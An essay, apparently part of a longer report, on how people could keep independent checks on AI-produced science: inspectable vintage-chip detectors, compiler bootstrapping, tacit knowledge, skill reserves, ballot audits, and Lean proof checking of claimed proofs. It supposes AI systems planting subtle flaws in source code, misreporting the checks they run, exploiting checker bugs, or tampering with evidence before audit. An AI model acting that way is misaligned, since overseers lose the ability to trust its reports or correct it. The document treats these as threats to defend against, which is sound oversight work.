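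Some checks are easy, such as measuring gravity by timing a pendulum. A pendulum one metre long takes about 200.7 seconds to swing back and forth 100 times, so a timing error of 0.2 seconds would change the calculated gravity by only 0.2 percent. A one-millimetre error in the length would change it by 0.1 percent. This is accurate enough for the LEGO balance, although a national instrument needs a specialised gravimeter. The weighing step also needs no computer, since a person can watch the laser spot and turn a knob until the balance is level. The moving step is harder to do by hand because it requires rapid readings of voltage and position. Someone could find *BL* with a known weight instead, but the result would depend on that weight, as with any ordinary scale.

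Commercial instruments are usually harder to inspect. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) review radiation detectors for arms control and note that several rely on bought-in components with their own small processors and secret firmware. Their earlier prototype ran open-source software, but the design of its processor and circuit board was secret.

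More of the measurement system may soon run through software. The international conference that governs the metric system met in October 2026 and passed a resolution on the system's "further digital transformation", according to BIPM's *The 28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026). Calibration certificates could at least make the software visible. BIPM already recommends that they name the consensus value they rely on, and they could also state which programs produced a result and whether any person had read those programs.

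### Chips and programs small enough to check

People who checked an AI system with instruments that AI had designed would be in much the same position as arms inspectors who must rely on a device that could be rigged. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead, an inspector may want proof that it is real. Detailed radiation measurements would supply this, but they would also reveal the weapon's design. The proposed solution is a device that takes the measurements and displays only pass or fail. The country must be sure that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to pass a fake. Kütt and Glaser report that 30 years of research have not produced a device that satisfies both sides, mainly because they cannot trust the electronics.

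Kütt and Glaser built their detector around an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, is a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Kütt says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that scientists can check every transistor in the 6502. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for a person to read in full.

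The detector records the energies of 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them into 12 bands. It compares the count *M* in each band with the count *T* from a reference object that both sides accept as genuine, and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)²/*T*.

A high total means the two objects differ. In the tests, a small cobalt source stood in for a real warhead, and the same source with a little caesium added stood in for a fake. The researchers measured each 150 times, and the totals clearly separated the two. A measurement would take two or three minutes under inspection conditions, and the detector performed about as well as a modern one.

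Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust such old hardware. It has very little room for a hidden function, and its designers could not have planned to defeat a device that nobody had yet imagined. The second reason applies even more strongly to AI, because a chip made in 1982 cannot contain a flaw planted by a modern AI system. But people must be able to confirm the chip's age, because a company still makes the 6502 and a counterfeit could look identical from outside. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing chips with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope, but the microscope probably depends on modern software.

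People would also have to check the detector's ready-made power supply and the separate chip that digitises its signals. The detector can handle at most 20,000 events a second and shows only whether an object matches the reference. A computer of this kind could probably record the LEGO balance's thousand readings a second, but an instrument that produces images or genetic sequences would generate more data than it could handle.

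For larger programs, reading the code is not enough, because computers run a translation of it made by another program, called a compiler. A rigged compiler can add a flaw to everything it translates, including new compilers, without leaving a trace in the code that people read. Programmers call this a "trusting trust" attack. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a defence developed by volunteers who maintain a free operating system. They build their software step by step from a program of only 357 bytes.

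This seed program does little more than turn pairs of typed characters into the bytes they represent. Its source is a list of such pairs with explanatory comments, so a person can compare the source with the program byte by byte. For this reason, Guix counts the program itself as readable source. The seed builds a slightly more capable translator, which builds a better one, and so on up to a simple C compiler. That compiler builds old versions of a standard compiler, which build newer ones, until the chain supports more than 22,000 software packages.

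When Guix announced this, the process still needed a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes, roughly 70,000 times the size of the seed, to run the first steps. The developers had also not yet dealt with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. More fundamentally, the method shows only that a program matches its source. If an AI system has put a subtle flaw in the source, the flaw will survive every step, and no team could read the source of 22,000 packages closely enough to rule out such flaws.

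The two approaches are also hard to combine, because the seed runs on a modern processor that nobody can inspect transistor by transistor, and the 6502 is far too small to run modern software. For now, people can fully inspect a measurement only if it can be done with a few thousand bytes of code on a very slow chip. Many measurements of mass, temperature, voltage and radiation are that simple.

The Guix developers discovered that programmers had worked out much of this method in the early 1990s and then forgotten it. Since then, the standard compiler had changed so that building it required a compiler for C++, a more complicated language. The developers got round this by starting from an old version, which they could do only because someone had kept a copy. They also had to adapt old code for a newer type of processor, which required people who understood that code.

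### Repeating an experiment from written records

Experiments can be even harder than software to recover from records. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves.

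Some of the difficulty came from secrecy. Rival laboratories answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, and one scientist admitted to telling the truth but not the whole truth. In other cases, the people with a working laser did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found this impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

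It is easy to tell whether a laser works, but a measurement is harder to judge when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a measurement that took other laboratories about 20 years to repeat. Physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an extremely long time after being set ringing, with a quality factor, or *Q*, of up to 400 million. A higher *Q* means the vibration fades more slowly. Laboratories elsewhere could not get above about 50 million. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread or wire, and any vibration that escapes into the loop lowers the reading.

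In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. The two teams did not get a high reading on either visit, but the Glasgow team saw how carefully the Russians worked and became convinced that the Russian result was correct. The Moscow physicist returned to Glasgow in 1999, and after another week he and the Glasgow team measured a *Q* above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

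A team that fails to repeat an AI system's experiment would face the same doubt about whether the claim is false or the team lacks the skill. The Glasgow team resolved this by inviting someone who had done the measurement, but if robots had done all the original work, there would be nobody to invite. The Glasgow team also gave its trust before it had the evidence, and a plausible fraud might have won that trust too.

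Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that people pass on during such visits:

- tricks that experimenters keep secret or that journals have no room to print
- details that an expert doesn't think to mention and a newcomer doesn't know to ask about
- things that people have to see or feel for themselves
- habits that matter although nobody has noticed that they do
- abilities that people use without knowing how, as when they speak their own language correctly

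Longer and franker papers would completely solve only the first of these problems. Scientists eventually explain some of the unnoticed habits, and manufacturers can build others into automatic equipment. But then the knowledge stays with whoever designs the equipment, which in future may be an AI system.

An archive of experimental methods therefore needs people who still carry them out, as weapons programmes found when they tried to resume manufacturing. The archive still helps those people. Collins found that publications told laboratories what others had achieved, and he did not rule out that someone could build the laser from written sources. He also describes a later article with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. One American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned its authors to check the measurements.

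### Records from before AI-generated text

Old records also have the advantage that AI could not have written them. AI-generated text became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a book printed before then is very unlikely to contain any. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors have similarly valued steel made before the first nuclear explosions, because later steel picked up traces of radioactive fallout.

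For a digital file, an old date is weaker evidence, because a computer can change the date along with the contents. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. If libraries print the hash on paper and keep copies in many places, people can later recalculate it and compare it with the printed one to see whether the file has changed. But a hash printed in 2026 cannot reveal changes made before then, so the most valuable digital copies are on discs or tapes that have been offline since before 2022. Printed journals in several libraries are better still, because to falsify the record someone would have to alter every copy without being noticed.

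An early date rules out AI authorship but not error or fraud, and science had plenty of both before 2022. An archive that stops in 2022 also contains nothing about later drugs, materials or machines, so it would be most useful for knowledge that changes slowly, such as the melting points of pure metals, standard methods of chemical analysis and the source code of old compilers. For anything newer, the base would have to make its own measurements and fix those records as it went. The "knowledge sanctuaries" that Marchal and colleagues propose could hold both collections, as long as the staff kept them separate.

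Physical objects can serve as records too. BIPM still keeps the old kilogram and its six official copies in the same conditions as before 2019, so people can check whether its mass is changing. A sealed sample of pure tin would be a similar record for a human-operable base. Editing a database can't change tin's melting point, so melting a little of the sample would test both the published figure and the thermometer.

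People would have to use such an archive to find out what is missing from it. *Replication after Collins*, a study of how psychologists repeat one another's experiments, found that repeating them forces researchers to think about the role of tacit knowledge and what should count as the same experiment. New staff at a base could repeat several archived experiments each year and write down whatever they had to work out for themselves. They should do this while people who know the methods are still available to explain why an attempt failed.

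## Have societies kept older skills in reserve before?

Navies, weapons laboratories, factories and election offices have tried to preserve an older way of working alongside its replacement. Some of these reserves worked when people needed them, but others had almost disappeared by then.

### Navigation by the stars

To find a ship's position without electronics, a navigator measures the angle between the horizon and a star with a sextant and notes the exact time. Printed tables show where on Earth the star would appear at that height. Each sighting gives a line on the chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. An error of a sixtieth of a degree in the angle shifts a line by one nautical mile, and a clock four seconds wrong can shift the position by about as much. Satellite navigation is accurate to within feet, while a skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles, according to a US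 Naval Academy instructor in the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation*.

The U.S. Naval Academy taught celestial navigation for more than a century, then cut the course in 1998 after a review panel judged it outdated. The Navy ended training in the fleet in 2006. It brought training back for ships' navigators in 2011 and for academy students in 2015, and planned to extend it to enlisted sailors in 2016. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, dates the academy's decision to 2006. But a local newspaper covered the end of the course in June 1998, so 1998 is probably right for the full course, though some lessons may have continued.

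The U.S. Navy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars to save time, since they also had to learn a complicated electronic charting system. It brought the training back because it feared that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. By 2016 anyone could buy a jammer online, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*, and at least one Navy ship had run aground partly because of problems with its electronic navigation.

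The academy's new teaching was three hours within an existing third-year course, with slides, homework and tests. The Navy calls this "familiarization", which seems accurate. Nearly 600 students a year also see the method used at sea during summer training. But the pilots in the 1971 experiment, who had trained properly, forgot procedures after four months without flying. Someone who has had three hours of lessons probably couldn't fix a ship's position several years later. The lessons do preserve what the Navy would need to teach more people, including instructors, a textbook and a place in the timetable. That would help in a long war, but not immediately after satellites were lost.

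The reserve cost little to restore, partly because the academy had kept its $1,500 sextants when museums and yacht owners asked for them. An instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, also shared his materials. The Navigation Foundation, a volunteer society that a retired captain started in the early 1980s to keep the skill alive, once had more than 500 navigators. It disbanded in 2002 because, as its founder told the Los Angeles Times, the old navigators had all died. Unlike a college, which gets new students every year, the foundation evidently didn't find enough new people to learn the skill.

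### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in some US nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The United States had made Fogbank in the 1980s but since closed the plant and dismantled everything except a small pilot line. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), few records of the process existed and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

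NNSA recognised the danger in 2000 and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise on the pilot line in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. Every part of the plan went wrong. The plant opened about a year late, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over its construction. Work on the pilot line stopped for a time after 2003 because NNSA moved the money to other warheads. NNSA also set the substitute aside, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, although its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

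In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the warhead was a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

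Surprisingly, at least some of the trouble arose because the new Fogbank was purer than the original. According to a 2009 article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff had reconstructed the process from old records, but the warhead needed the missing impurity, so they had to change the process to put it back. Better records might not have helped, because the workers of the 1980s may not have known that the impurity mattered, just as Collins's laser builders did not always know which details did.

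In a reply published in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies losing the recipe but accepts that retirements made the restart harder. The Center argues that GAO had found bad management rather than a lack of expertise. GAO's evidence supports both bad management and lost expertise as explanations. Better managers would probably have avoided much of the delay, but the restart would have needed far less management if the plant and its staff had still been there. NNSA had recovered the process by 2008, and says that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

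### Designing weapons without testing them

The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so a growing share of its weapon designers have never seen one of their designs tested. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the knowledge needed to design these weapons could decay. Designers told them that computer programs and written records did not replace judgement, which newcomers acquired over years of work beside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed to countries that had extensive information and still took years to build a bomb. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, for example, but Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to build and test its own bomb.

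They concluded that if one generation stopped designing weapons and taught no successors, a later one would have to reinvent them. It could do so, but the work would take time and involve mistakes. The knowledge can be concentrated in very few people. Fialka reports in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* that one designer who retired from the laboratory could claim 42 tested warheads, when China had tested 45 in its entire history.

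Published science may be enough to recover a principle long after people have lost the craft needed to use it. According to Nautilus, the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper in under three years, but they never had to manufacture their bomb, and Fogbank was a manufacturing problem. In a human-operable base, the people who can grow a crystal or align an instrument may therefore be harder to replace than those who know the theory.

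In 2015, Congress responded to the risk of decay by creating a "stockpile responsiveness" programme. The U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program* requires the Energy Department to "continually exercise" every capability needed to design, certify and produce a nuclear weapon, and to pass skills and direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. In practice, staff design and build prototypes and fly them on test missiles, without nuclear explosions. In a separate intelligence programme, less experienced designers practise by studying weapons unlike those in the US stockpile.

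The responsiveness programme received $69 million in fiscal year 2025 and $70 million in 2026, about a third of one percent of that year's regular budget for nuclear weapons. A separate law added $80 million. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists the 2027 request as $174.5 million in two tables and $153.3 million in a third, apparently because someone swapped two rows. These figures are not final. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) notes that a House committee had proposed giving NNSA 17 percent less than it requested overall.

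Some of the increase has little to do with keeping a reserve. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* that NNSA is moving the programme into a $499 million effort to develop new weapons faster. Designers may learn more from real projects than from exercises, and Congress may fund real projects more willingly. But an organisation under pressure to deliver has less time for practice that produces nothing it can use. A base funded for its ordinary research could face the same pressure.

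It is hard to judge whether the exercises work, because only an explosion would test a whole weapon. The laboratories can at least compare their calculations with data from more than 1,000 past US tests. They are also digitising their old papers and films, and the Department of Energy wants to speed this up with AI tools that index and catalogue the documents. That would make the archive easier to search, but people who relied only on the AI-made index might never notice what it had missed. A human-operable base that used AI to index its records would also need to keep the originals and a human-made catalogue.

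### Working by hand after a cyberattack

On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across the screen and could not stop it. The attackers also damaged the equipment that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely, so repairing the computers alone would not have restored remote control.

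Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre credit this manual work for the recovery. The companies worked with limited automation for months afterwards. When hackers cut power to part of Kyiv a year later, staff again restored it by hand, in a little over an hour.

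Nobody seems to have built this reserve on purpose. The breakers still had manual controls, and the companies still had crews who knew how to use them. Keeping it therefore cost almost nothing extra, but a company could easily have removed it during an upgrade. Security specialists warned at the time that some US utilities might take longer to recover because their equipment was more automated. In 2019 Congress set up a pilot programme to study whether simpler devices, including manual controls, could protect the most important parts of the US grid.

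Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had a harder recovery. On 19 March 2019, criminals encrypted files on its computers around the world and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay and told its plants to work manually. Its smelters kept running with more work by hand. The division that shapes aluminium into parts fell to about half its normal output, then recovered to 70 to 80 percent within about a week. The unit that makes building components relied heavily on computers to manage its orders, and it almost stopped.

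Norsk Hydro's staff worked from printed order lists, and the BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way. The company estimated its losses at 550 to 650 million kroner (about $65 million to $75 million) in the first half of 2019. The manual methods prevented a complete shutdown, but they depended on people who happened to be alive, nearby and willing to help, and after another ten years of retirements there might have been none.

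### Counting ballots by hand

Electricity crews and aluminium workers had to replace a system that had visibly failed. Election auditors are a closer parallel to a human-operable base, because they check machines that appear to be working.

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, many US counties replaced punch cards with touchscreen machines. Some of these machines kept no paper record, so officials had nothing independent to recount. Computer scientists objected, and most states eventually returned to paper, especially after Russian interference in the 2016 election. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017. In these audits, officials read a random sample of paper ballots and keep adding to it until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand.

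One method, BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012, requires only simple arithmetic. Suppose Alice beat Bob by 55 percent to 45 in the machine count. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots, multiplying the score by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, for each Alice ballot and by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, for each Bob ballot. They stop when the score reaches 10.

If the election was a tie, the two multipliers balance out on average, and the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10. If Alice lost, the chance is even lower. The audit therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of approving the wrong winner, and officials who want more certainty can set a higher target.

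If the reported result is right and the margin is 10 percentage points, the auditors will need to read about 470 ballots on average, whether the election had 100,000 voters or 10 million. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the average rises to about 46,000 ballots. If two people spend two minutes finding and reading each ballot, the first audit takes about 31 hours of staff time and the second about 3,100.

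In Georgia in 2020, the margin for president was about 0.3 percentage points. At that margin, the same method would have needed a sample of around half a million ballots, so officials instead counted all five million by hand, in less than a week. They confirmed the winner and found several thousand ballots that four counties had left out of their original totals, mostly because of human error. The most expensive part of such a reserve may be the record it relies on. After years of using paperless machines, Georgia spent more than $100 million on a new system that prints ballots.

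The audit also protects against someone who knows it is coming. After the machines have reported their results, Colorado officials roll ten-sided dice in public to start the random selection of ballots. A programmer who had rigged the machines could not know in advance which ballots people would read, and could not change the marks on the paper afterwards.

### Why some reserves worked

The best results came where people had used the older method recently. Ukrainian crews knew how to operate their breakers, while nobody had made Fogbank in quantity for over a decade. These are only a few well-known cases that differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits the evidence on how individuals lose skill. It also suggests that a human-operable base should do some real work every month instead of waiting for an emergency.

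Someone also has to be responsible for the reserve and able to protect it. The Navy's most senior officer ordered the academy to teach celestial navigation again and made it a formal requirement for officers. The manager of the W76 programme, by contrast, saw the Fogbank plant falling behind but could only complain to headquarters.

A visible threat helps secure money and attention, but it is an unreliable basis for maintaining a skill. The Navy gave up the sextant when satellites seemed safe and took it up again once they seemed vulnerable. People would probably relax in the same way after years of correct AI answers, as they do in Meng's model. Election audits are a better example to follow, because officials in states such as Colorado must conduct them whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

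All these reserves backed up tools that people already understood, an advantage that a human-operable base might lack. A navigator knows that a satellite receiver finds the ship's position, and can find it less precisely with a sextant. NNSA knew what Fogbank had to do. If an AI system presents a new kind of material or a theory in unfamiliar terms, people may have no older method to fall back on. If every laboratory has adopted AI at about the same time, there may also be no equivalent of the Merchant Marine Academy.

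None of these reserves had to check a mind more capable than the people who maintained them, either. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid were skilled, but they were human, and they could not operate a substation's manual levers remotely. Ballot audits come closest to overcoming this difficulty, because auditors need not understand how a machine might cheat. They only have to read marked ballots, which is no harder when the cheater is far more intelligent than they are.

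Even so, an audit is only reliable if the paper ballots are correct. In a 2020 study of 241 people in a mock election, Bernhard and colleagues secretly changed one vote on every ballot that the machines printed. Without special prompting, voters reported only 6.6 percent of the errors to a poll worker. An audit of those ballots would have confirmed the false result. A more capable adversary would have a strong reason to attack the record before people checked it, so in a human-operable base, people would have to control how evidence is collected as well as how it is read.

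## Which mathematical results can people check but not find?

Some mathematical answers are far easier to check than to find. Anyone can confirm by hand that 8051 = 83 × 97, since 83 × 100 is 8300 and subtracting 83 × 3 leaves 8051. Finding the factors takes longer. Someone who tried the primes in order would succeed only at the 23rd, unless they noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The check is the same whether the factors came from a person, an AI system or a lucky guess.

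As numbers grow, the gap widens between the work of factoring them and the work of checking the factors. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number into two 125-digit primes, using computing time equal to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Multiplying the two primes by hand to check the answer would take 15,625 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions, which a patient person could finish in a week or so. The staff of a human-operable base could use problems like this to test claims from a system far more capable than they are.

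### Certificates

A certificate is extra information that makes an answer much easier to check than to find. The factor 83 is a certificate that 8051 is not prime. Showing that a number is prime takes a cleverer certificate, because a prime has no factors other than 1 and itself. Trying every divisor works for small numbers but would take far too long for a number with 100 digits.

In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. For 257, the certificate is the number 3, together with the fact that 256 is 2⁸. The checker starts with 3 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 257:

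3, 9, 81, 136, 249, 64, 241, 256, 1.

These are the remainders of 3¹, 3², 3⁴ and so on up to 3²⁵⁶ on division by 257. Because 3²⁵⁶ gives 1, the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat in a cycle whose length divides 256. The length cannot be 128 or any smaller divisor, because 3¹²⁸ gives 256 and not 1. The cycle therefore contains 256 different remainders. None of them shares a factor with 257, because multiplying any of them by enough 3s gives a remainder of 1. There are only 256 non-zero remainders, so no number from 2 to 256 shares a factor with 257, and 257 is prime.

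For most primes p, the certificate must also list the prime factors of p − 1, with a certificate that each factor is prime. The whole certificate is still short enough to check, although finding the factors may be very hard.

Many claims have no known short certificate. If an AI system proposes a 9,000-kilometre route through 1,000 towns, anyone can check its length by adding up the distances, but nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would always prove that no shorter route exists. Claims that a search found nothing often have the same problem, and a checker may have to repeat the whole search. People who commission work from AI could therefore ask for answers that come with certificates, even if these take longer to produce.

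### Moving trust from the prover to the checker

A proof is a kind of certificate for a theorem, but proofs in ordinary mathematical prose skip steps, and a referee can miss a gap. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory check all of this by hand, but there are so many steps that they use a proof checker such as Lean.

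People have to trust only one part of Lean, a small program called the kernel. It takes a formal statement and a proof from a person or an AI system and checks every step of the proof against fixed rules. People don't need to trust the prover, which may have used methods that no person could follow, but they do need to trust the computer that runs the kernel and their own reading of the formal statement.

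Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be common. Hales's example is the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long.

Kernels can have faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof exploited a missing check. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language, also accepted the disproof because that version had an unrelated fault. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after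 someone reported the bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, uses this case to question the value of separate checkers, and knows of no instance of one catching a false proof that a kernel had accepted. De Moura's account provides a partial answer. After the incident, an OpenAI researcher used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every mistake the system found. But these mistakes came from a deliberate search, and nobody had yet published a false proof that relied on them.

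Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs of soundness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved, under the same supervision, that con-leche cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so relying on a checker written by an AI system is less circular than it may seem. Still, a fault in the official kernel could in principle affect both checkers. The base would be safer with at least one checker that people had written and read themselves.

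Checking a proof also takes a computer that is reliable and large enough. A fault in the compiler or the memory could make a sound checker give the wrong answer, so con-leche has a counterpart, con-ron, written in a different programming language. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A base should own such a machine so that it never has to borrow one from the company whose claim it is checking.

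So far there is little sign that AI systems look for faults in checkers unprompted. Breitner (2026), who designed con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. That is mildly reassuring about present systems, but a human-operable base has to allow for a system that would try without being asked.

### Reading the statement

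A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they think it does. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

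Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because a sound kernel would reject every attempt. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose a theorem says that every object with property A also has property B, but A is mistakenly defined so that no object has it. The statement is then true because there can be no counterexample, and the kernel will accept a very short proof. A reader who saw only the theorem's name and the checker's approval would think somebody had solved a hard problem.

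Some statements take a long time to read. Buzzard reports that a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for Lean. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, but people have checked it carefully.

The code may also prove something other than the result people care about. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 papers. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but someone who heard only that the papers "came with Lean proofs" could easily have assumed it did.

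Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may differ from the written proof that people read. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down. An AI system translating a written argument into Lean succeeds if Lean's kernel accepts the result, so it can change the argument. The formal theorem still holds, but Lean's check does not show that the written argument is sound, so anyone who learned the mathematics from the written version would need to check that version separately.

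### The Riemann hypothesis

The most important test of these methods so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's zeros, apart from some "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. If it is true, mathematicians can guarantee a much smaller margin of error when they estimate how many primes lie below any large number. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that thousands of papers had already assumed the hypothesis was true.

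Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean in 175,187 files, but no full written proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Lean proof the next day. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 26 working years to read the code.

They could do this quickly because people had already written and checked the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding it to Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. The statement is also short: if the zeta function is zero at a point that is neither a trivial zero nor the number 1, then that point lies on the critical line.

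Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the checks behind the certification, and Maier describes others from the same days. The division of labour was roughly this:

| Question | What people did | What they took from software |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory read the definitions | Very little |
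| Does Alpöge's code prove that statement? | Volunteers put the statement in a separate file | Two programs compared it with the theorem in the code |
| Does the proof add assumptions? | They could read a list of three standard axioms | Programs produced the list and searched for shortcuts |
| Does every step follow? | Nobody read all the steps | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted them |
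| Are the checkers sound? | People wrote some and supervised the writing of others | Two checkers have computer-checked proofs of soundness |

Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same result. The checkers worked on an exported file, so malicious code hidden in the original could not affect them.

Some of the checks used AI. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude Code to run the proof through Lean's kernel and nanoda at the University of Waterloo. Claude had helped to find the proof, and an AI system that runs a check could in principle misreport the outcome. For a human-operable base, somebody should therefore repeat the run without AI, which anyone can do with the scripts Rubinstein published.

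On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein's team found that all six kernels they ran accepted it, in a five-hour run. One person could read it in about five weeks at ten seconds a line, though hardly anyone could understand it at that speed. An edition of about 300,000 lines is meant to be more readable.

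People can also test some consequences of the theorem by hand. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number *n* above 5040, the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*). For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. For 5040 itself, they add up to 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237, so the inequality fails, but it is only claimed for numbers above 5040. A single failure above 5040 would have disproved the hypothesis, but no number of successful checks could prove it, so people rely on the formal proof.

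Understanding came much more slowly than certification. Three days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. By then Rubinstein had produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements without proving any of them outright.

The certification also doesn't cover other claims about the proof, such as its length. Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages in his note, and several commentators repeated the figure. He later admitted it was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026).

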